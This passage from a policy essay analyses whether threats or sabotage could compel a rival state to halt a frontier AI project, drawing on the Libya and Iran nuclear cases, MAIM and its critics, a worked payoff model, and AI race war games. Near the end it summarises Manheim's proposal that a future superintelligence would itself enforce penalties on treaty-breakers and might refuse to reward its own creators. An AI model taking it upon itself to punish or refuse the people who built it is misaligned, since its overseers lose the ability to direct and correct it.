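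In return Libya could expect an end to sanctions, normal relations and, by implication, acceptance of Muammar Gaddafi's rule. Both sides largely delivered. Libya let American and British teams remove its nuclear equipment in 2004, and the United States lifted most sanctions that year and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006. So Libya did decide to stop, partly because of pressure. But it was an easy case in some respects, because much of the equipment was still in crates and Gaddafi had been trying to end his isolation for years, so C was low.

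In 2011 NATO aircraft intervened against Gaddafi's forces during an uprising, and rebels killed him that October. The intervention was a response to his attacks on the uprising, not to his old weapons programs, but other governments still drew a lesson about what such promises were worth. Within days of the first strikes, North Korea's foreign ministry said that the disarmament deal had been a way of making Libya defenseless. Gaddafi's rudimentary nuclear program may well not have produced a usable weapon by 2011, but a government deciding whether to disarm has to consider what will protect it in a later quarrel about something else. After 2011, a promise limited to the weapons issue was poor protection. In Pauly's terms, the intervention raised s for the other governments watching.

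In a paper for the Toda Peace Institute, Pauly classes North Korea's denuclearization as a compellent goal and warns that pursuing compellence can undermine deterrence. He therefore wants military signals on the Korean Peninsula to support deterrence only.

### Iran

Iran's nuclear program has faced sabotage, sanctions, negotiation and open attack, which makes it the best case for distinguishing delays caused by force from a decision to stop.

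Stuxnet, a computer worm that became public in 2010, damaged about a thousand centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. Most analysts attribute it to the United States and Israel, which have not acknowledged it. Iran replaced the machines and kept expanding, and by 2013 it had installed about 19,000. The UN Security Council had demanded since 2006 that Iran suspend enrichment, but no one told Iran that the malfunctions would end if it complied. Any delay the worm caused was therefore the result of brute force rather than a threat.

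Iran chose to limit its nuclear program under the 2015 agreement. It cut its installed centrifuges by about two-thirds, shipped out most of its enriched uranium, and accepted inspections along with limits lasting ten to fifteen years. In return, the other parties lifted nuclear-related sanctions and dropped their earlier demand that Iran stop enrichment altogether. A researcher coding cases strictly would count that demand as a failure because Iran agreed only to a limit, but the agreement still constrained the program more than Stuxnet had.

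The United States left the agreement in May 2018, while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. Two weeks later Secretary of State Mike Pompeo listed twelve demands, several of them about missiles and Iran's conduct in the region. This closely matches Schelling's worry about the second mile. Iran began exceeding the agreement's limits in 2019, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 percent, close to weapons grade.

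In spring 2025 President Trump gave Iran about two months to reach a new agreement. Israel attacked on June 13, just after that period ended and two days before a planned round of talks, and American aircraft struck three nuclear sites on June 22. One could see this as a compeller carrying out a threat after its deadline. It could equally suggest to Iran that negotiating offered no protection.

The strikes did serious damage, but American estimates of how long they delayed the program ranged from a few months to two years. Iran then suspended cooperation with the inspectors, who could no longer verify what had happened to about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. UN sanctions returned that September, and Iran still refused to give up enrichment. As of autumn 2025, force had set the program back but had not led Iran to end it, and had made the remaining material harder to monitor.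 The situation may have changed by late 2026.

### Coercion between near-equals

Libya and Iran were much weaker than the states pressing them. Womack (2025), in *Contra Schelling*, argues that Schelling's coercive strategy assumed such dominance and that the assumption no longer holds. He describes a "multinodal" world, in which even small states have many partners and so can resist or get around pressure. Coercion is then less likely to work and more likely to damage the coercer's other relationships. Sanctions, for instance, encourage the target and everyone watching to reduce their dependence on the country that imposes them.

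The United States and China are a particularly hard case for such threats. Womack thinks that neither could eliminate the other without probably destroying itself, and that their strengths differ enough that each tends to misread the other. If he is right, neither can expect the other to stop a major AI program simply because it was told to. A demand for mutual limits is more likely to succeed. This departs from Schelling less than Womack's title suggests, since Womack credits him with seeking common interests with the Soviet Union, above all in avoiding nuclear war.

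Womack interprets how world politics has changed but does not test his interpretation against success rates. Sechser's figures don't fit it well. If militarily stronger states were already doing worse before 2001, losing dominance may hurt a coercer less than Womack implies. But those figures provide little evidence about equals, because only 20 of the 242 pairs had a major power on both sides.

### From weapons programs to AI projects

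Gaddafi could order an end to his nuclear program because the state owned it and it had few other uses. Much frontier AI work belongs to companies, so a government that gives in to a foreign threat must then coerce its own firms. It may have to stop several at once so that none gains by continuing. Sechser's data don't cover threats aimed directly at a company, since he excluded non-state targets. They also don't cover the kind of anonymous sabotage MAIM would involve, unless it comes with an explicit demand and a threat of force.

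AI's general usefulness makes a demand to halt harder to accept. Iran could say it wanted enriched uranium for power stations, but negotiators could still separate most civilian enrichment from weapons work by counting centrifuges and capping enrichment levels. The chips that train a dangerous model can also serve ordinary customers, and no measure of a model's danger is as widely accepted. A halt would therefore put more at risk than Libya gave up, and the threatener would find it harder to show exactly how much it wanted stopped. Loss aversion could make companies and governments even more reluctant to comply if they already count the expected profits and military advantages as theirs.

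In one respect, the older cases may understate what a threat could achieve. Sechser and Fuhrmann attribute part of the weakness of nuclear compellence to the coercer's limited stakes. A government that believed a rival's AI project endangered its survival would have more reason to carry out its threat, which would make the threat more credible to the rival. But the same fear would make it harder for the rival to believe that the government would hold back if the halt were partial or the government could not verify it.

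## Setting the terms of a demand to halt

A government that wants a rival to halt an AI project has to make halting better for the rival than carrying on. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary on MAIM for the research organization RAND, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) doubted that a threat of sabotage can do this. A state loses its program whether it halts or a rival destroys the program. Halting therefore has "essentially the same costs as being the victim of a MAIM attack," while a state that carries on has a chance that the attack will fail.

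Hendrycks and Khoja answer that threats can be worth making even against a rival that will not give up. If a government threatens sabotage mainly over the riskiest methods, such as an intelligence recursion, the rival has a reason to use safer ones. Spending resources on hardening its project against sabotage would also slow the rival down. They also doubt that a state would press on regardless once it expected a strong response.

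This works better for some demands than for others. A state that gives up one dangerous method keeps the rest of its program, so it loses much less by complying than it would in an attack. A state that halts all frontier development keeps far less, so the RAND objection still applies to that demand. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), separates two claims in the argument for MAIM. One is a prediction that threats or sabotage will keep the United States from developing superintelligence alone. The other is a recommendation that the United States and China advance slowly together under the continuing threat of sabotage. Slowing and steering a rival may be enough for the recommendation, but the prediction holds only if threats or sabotage actually stop the United States from developing superintelligence alone.

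### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A state has an AI project, and a rival threatens to sabotage it unless the state halts work.

- p is the chance that the sabotage works and ends the project.
- V is the value of the prize if the project succeeds.
- q is the chance that the rival wins if this state has no project.
- L is the state's loss if the rival wins.
- C is what the state must still pay to finish.
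- K is any punishment added to successful sabotage.

Assume that success shuts the rival out. A state that halts saves C but faces an expected loss of qL. A state that goes on pays C and wins V if the sabotage fails. If the sabotage works, it suffers K and faces the same expected loss of qL. It does better to go on if

(1 − p)(V + qL) > C + pK.

If V and L are both 100, p = 0.7, q = 0.5 and K = 0, the left side is 45. Under the same threat, a state with a remaining cost of 60 doesn't begin, but one with a remaining cost of 20 continues, since what it has already spent no longer affects the decision. Sabotage needs a 60 percent chance of success to deter the new project and about an 87 percent chance to stop the nearly finished one. As C approaches zero, the required chance approaches 100 percent, which is the extreme case of the RAND objection.

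Added punishment can make up the difference. With 20 left to pay, K has to exceed about 36. If the rival is reliably restrained, so that q = 0, K only has to exceed about 14. A reward for halting would also work if it were above 25. It can be smaller than the punishment because the state is certain to collect the reward but suffers the punishment only 70 percent of the time. But the threatener has to pay the reward whenever it succeeds, while a successful threat costs little.

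These calculations assume that a state that halts escapes punishment. Under the assurance dilemma, the state may doubt this, and if it sees a 30 percent chance of suffering K anyway, K has to exceed 62.5 instead of 36. The calculations also leave out humiliation, which makes halting less attractive, and the possibility that the state misjudges p or that the threatener mistakes an ordinary project for a dangerous one.

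Sabotage may also delay the project without stopping it. Abecassis, in his essay for MIRI, thinks this is the likely result, because developers can return to the last good version of a model and an attack on hardware would probably reach only part of it. If half of the apparently successful attacks cause a delay that doesn't change who wins, p falls to 0.35 and the left side rises from 45 to 97.5. The state would then begin even the project with 60 left to pay.

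Finally, V assumes that the state can control what it builds. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models a race between two countries to build AGI, meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Each country chooses between a baseline pace and a faster one that pays less attention to risk. Both are more likely to accelerate when the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risks of speed, and cooperation is more stable when it doesn't. Neither can halt, because one country always develops AGI in this model. The model still suggests that convincing a rival's leaders that their own project endangers them could partly replace a threat. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) similarly finds that adding cumulative risks, such as misuse and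 misalignment, to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

### Choosing the terms

A government can demand a freeze, under which the target trains no models more powerful than those it has, or a rollback, under which the target deletes models or dismantles computing clusters. A freeze is easier to describe, and it is easier to accept because the target keeps its existing products and income. But developers can improve a finished model considerably with further training and better supporting software, as Abecassis notes. A freeze is therefore failing if the target's models keep getting more capable, even without a new large training run.

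A rollback makes sense if existing models are already too dangerous. It raises Schelling's question of how far back to go. It is also hard to verify, because a developer can hide a copy of a model that it says it has deleted. If a deleted capability returns sooner than the target could have rebuilt it, the target probably kept a copy. A government that may want a rollback should say so at the start, because asking for one after a freeze would look like adding a new demand once the target had complied with the first.

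The worked example favors an early deadline. Suppose the project was already under way when the threat arrived, with 60 left to spend at 10 a month. For the first month and a half, the state does better to stop even without added punishment. After four months, stopping it takes a punishment of about 36. But the deadline must also leave enough time to comply, as Schelling warned, and a government may need new legal powers before it can stop several companies at once. Hurried talks also tend to go badly. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) reports that in *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game about an AI race, negotiations under time pressure near the end usually failed to find terms that satisfied both states. A deadline is backfiring if the target responds by speeding up, for example by bringing forward a training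 run, so that little remains to be spent when the date arrives.

Privacy makes concessions easier, as it did for Kennedy over the missiles in Turkey. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that critics could portray American negotiation under a Chinese threat as "giving in to blackmail," which might prevent a settlement even when the United States would benefit from one. However, a public demand reaches the companies and other governments whose cooperation a halt may need, and it is harder for the government making it to back down. As a compromise, a government can make the demand privately and publicly announce limits on its own AI program, without having to mention the demand. Privacy loses its advantage if the demand leaks and the target's leaders vow never to yield, but a public demand may provoke that vow immediately.

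Pressure that the threatener can lift gives the target something to gain by complying. A government can end sanctions or export controls, but it can't give back a destroyed datacenter. Destruction raises C, because the state has to rebuild, but it also removes part of what the state would have saved by halting. The escalation ladder that Hendrycks and Khoja recommend therefore has an advantage if it begins with measures the threatener can undo. However, such measures usually take effect slowly, and a project a few months from completion may finish before they do much harm. Smuggled chips and new domestic suppliers would be signs that the target is adapting instead of yielding. The threatener can also break the bargain by keeping sanctions in place after the target complies, perhaps because officials have found another use for them.

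Verification protects both sides, since a state that can prove it has halted is less likely to be sabotaged by mistake. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain that verification is difficult because military and civilian AI are so closely intertwined that inspectors would need access to military and commercial secrets. They propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military systems recognizable, for instance by requiring distinct hardware. Recognizing military systems would be less useful for a halt, where the concern is how capable a model is, whoever uses it.

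Hendrycks and Khoja mention checks on the location of chips and AI-assisted inspections of datacenters, which come closer to what is needed to verify a halt. But records of where the datacenters are and how they operate would also help a saboteur, so the target may show inspectors only the sites it has declared. Missing chips, or heavy power use at an undeclared site, would be early signs that the target was not complying.

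### Restraint by the side making the demand

The threatener can restrain itself by halting its own project, which lowers q, or by promising not to use superintelligence against the target, which lowers L. In the example, lowering q to zero reduced the necessary punishment from about 36 to about 14. Lowering L from 100 to 20 while keeping q at 0.5 reduces it to about 19.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) asks how the United States could make a promise of this kind believable, though for a different purpose, which is to keep adversaries from attacking the country out of fear that it will use AI to threaten their survival. One method is "tying hands," which means ensuring that breaking the promise would hurt the United States. A public pledge does this by putting the country's reputation at stake. Another method is a "foreclosure guarantee," a step that would make it difficult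 or impossible for the United States to threaten its adversaries' survival.

A pledge may not be enough, because the consequences of breaking it could look serious today but trivial to a state that AI has made overwhelmingly rich and powerful. An aggressive government could therefore pretend to be restrained until it had that power. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. They also describe a type shift problem, in which a state's intentions change because new leaders take office or because existing leaders, who may want more once they can take more, become more ambitious. An adversary also cannot count on American voters to punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign rival, especially if the country seems to gain by it.

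Patell and Guest conclude that restraint is hard to make credible if everyone is certain that the United States alone will obtain such power. They are more hopeful about realistic cases, in which adversaries doubt that AI can bring such dominance, or that the United States will achieve it or would want to use it against them. Reassurance then only has to keep adversaries' fear below the point at which they would attack, perhaps only until they catch up. Hendrycks and Khoja are more pessimistic and write that states "cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them".

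A demand to halt may not require settling this disagreement. The threatener can stop its own project now and let inspectors confirm that it has stopped, which is easier to check than a promise about what a future government will do with a future weapon. The target will have good reason to doubt the offer if the threatener keeps expanding its datacenters or its officials keep talking about winning the race.

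### Ways to avoid having to compel

Since stopping a project is harder than preventing one, Abecassis suggests drawing the red line earlier, at advanced chip fabrication or the concentration of computing power in datacenters. He lists seven conditions for deterrence. The first three are that nobody can get around the line, that the deterrer can monitor it, and that the deterrer can communicate it clearly. The others are that the deterrer has the capability and the will to act, that the threatened cost exceeds the gain, and that the target responds to costs and benefits. Chip factories and large datacenters are well suited to monitoring because they are big and take a long time to build. An early line also applies to projects while C is high.

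Abecassis accepts that this would delay other benefits of advanced AI. An early line also makes it harder to believe that the threatener is willing to carry out the threat, because a war over a chip factory that also supplies ordinary customers is harder to imagine than one over a rival's AI research. The proposal has also become less purely deterrent, because large AI datacenters already exist and a line drawn below their size would require their owners to shut them down or convert them. A limit on new factories or larger clusters would still be deterrence.

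In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes giving up the threat altogether. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. His strategy also includes better intelligence, continued investment in AI and, above all, resilience. He argues that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without using nuclear weapons. He also expects superintelligence to arrive through many uneven steps, so that no single moment gives either side absolute dominance. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon adds that AGI is unlikely to make a disarming nuclear strike reliable, partly because nobody could test such a strike under real conditions.

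If leaders believe this, V and L are both smaller and they have less reason to race or attack. Karl Mueller warns in the same collection that leaders' beliefs matter even if those beliefs are wrong. Many small steps can also come quickly, as the rise in Claude's share of Anthropic's research during 2026 suggests. Mazarr admits that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to be enough. His plan also would not halt anything, so apart from the work on alignment and control that he includes under resilience, it offers little to someone who mainly fears that developers will lose control of what they build.

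*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also puts resilience first. Under this strategy, the United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. The goal is to avoid disaster whatever course the AI race takes, not to win the race or slow it. A country that can survive a rival's success has a smaller L, so it has less to fear from halting. But protecting AI projects also lowers p. In the worked example, if L falls to 20 and p to 0.4, the left side rises from 45 to 66, so the state has more reason to continue. Resilience may therefore make war less likely but also make it harder to force a halt by threat.

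*Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks* (Manheim, 2026) proposes that states and companies publicly agree that anyone who breaks an AI agreement should lose more than they gained by breaking it. Manheim expects a future superintelligence to enforce this, so nobody has to impose the penalty before then. He argues that a system with roughly human values would understand treachery and might refuse to reward its creators for it. If the system didn't care about treachery, he argues, building it would be even more foolish.

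This would be deterrence, with a large K whose likelihood depends on the AI. But a government willing to break a treaty would probably also try to train its AI to obey the government and ignore the agreement. Manheim considers that self-defeating because such a system would be untrustworthy, but obedience might be exactly what the government wants. He claims only that the agreement would shift incentives "at least marginally." States would still have to negotiate the rules it protects.

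### What tabletop exercises found

The game *Intelligence Rising* usually has four teams, two playing governments and two playing technology companies. A facilitator decides the results of their actions, sometimes with dice. Gruetzemacher and colleagues drew on 43 games that three facilitators ran between September 2020 and July 2024. In quite a few of them, the side in second place attacked to keep the leader from developing the most advanced AI. Cyberattacks were often decisive late in a game, and attackers used them to steal research and to disrupt it. Military conflict never improved the outcome, because it destroyed computing capacity and safety research and gave the players a strong reason to rush.

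Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly, and at least one team with substantial AI resources usually broke it. The prospects were best when teams recognized the danger early, built trust over years and agreed on rigorous verification.

These results partly reflect how the game works. The rules may have encouraged cheating, since the teams had victory conditions to pursue and the facilitator could secretly ask each party to a treaty whether it would comply. The three facilitators helped design the game and wrote the paper, and they completed the standard record for only 17 of the 43 games. Many players came from circles already interested in AI risk.

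In Abecassis's exercises, by contrast, covert sabotage only slowed both sides. Timing could explain some of the difference, because a team attacked on the last turn of a game has no chance to rebuild.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of an exercise about how an American administration would respond to a rival's project. Participants first learned that China had decided on a $200 billion program to reach AGI within twelve months, and then that an American company claimed to have reached it. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity favored countering China's progress or speeding up America's, while those who emphasized safety were willing to give up some advantage for an understanding with China. All the participants played advisers to an American president, so the exercise can't show how Beijing would have responded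 to a demand to halt.
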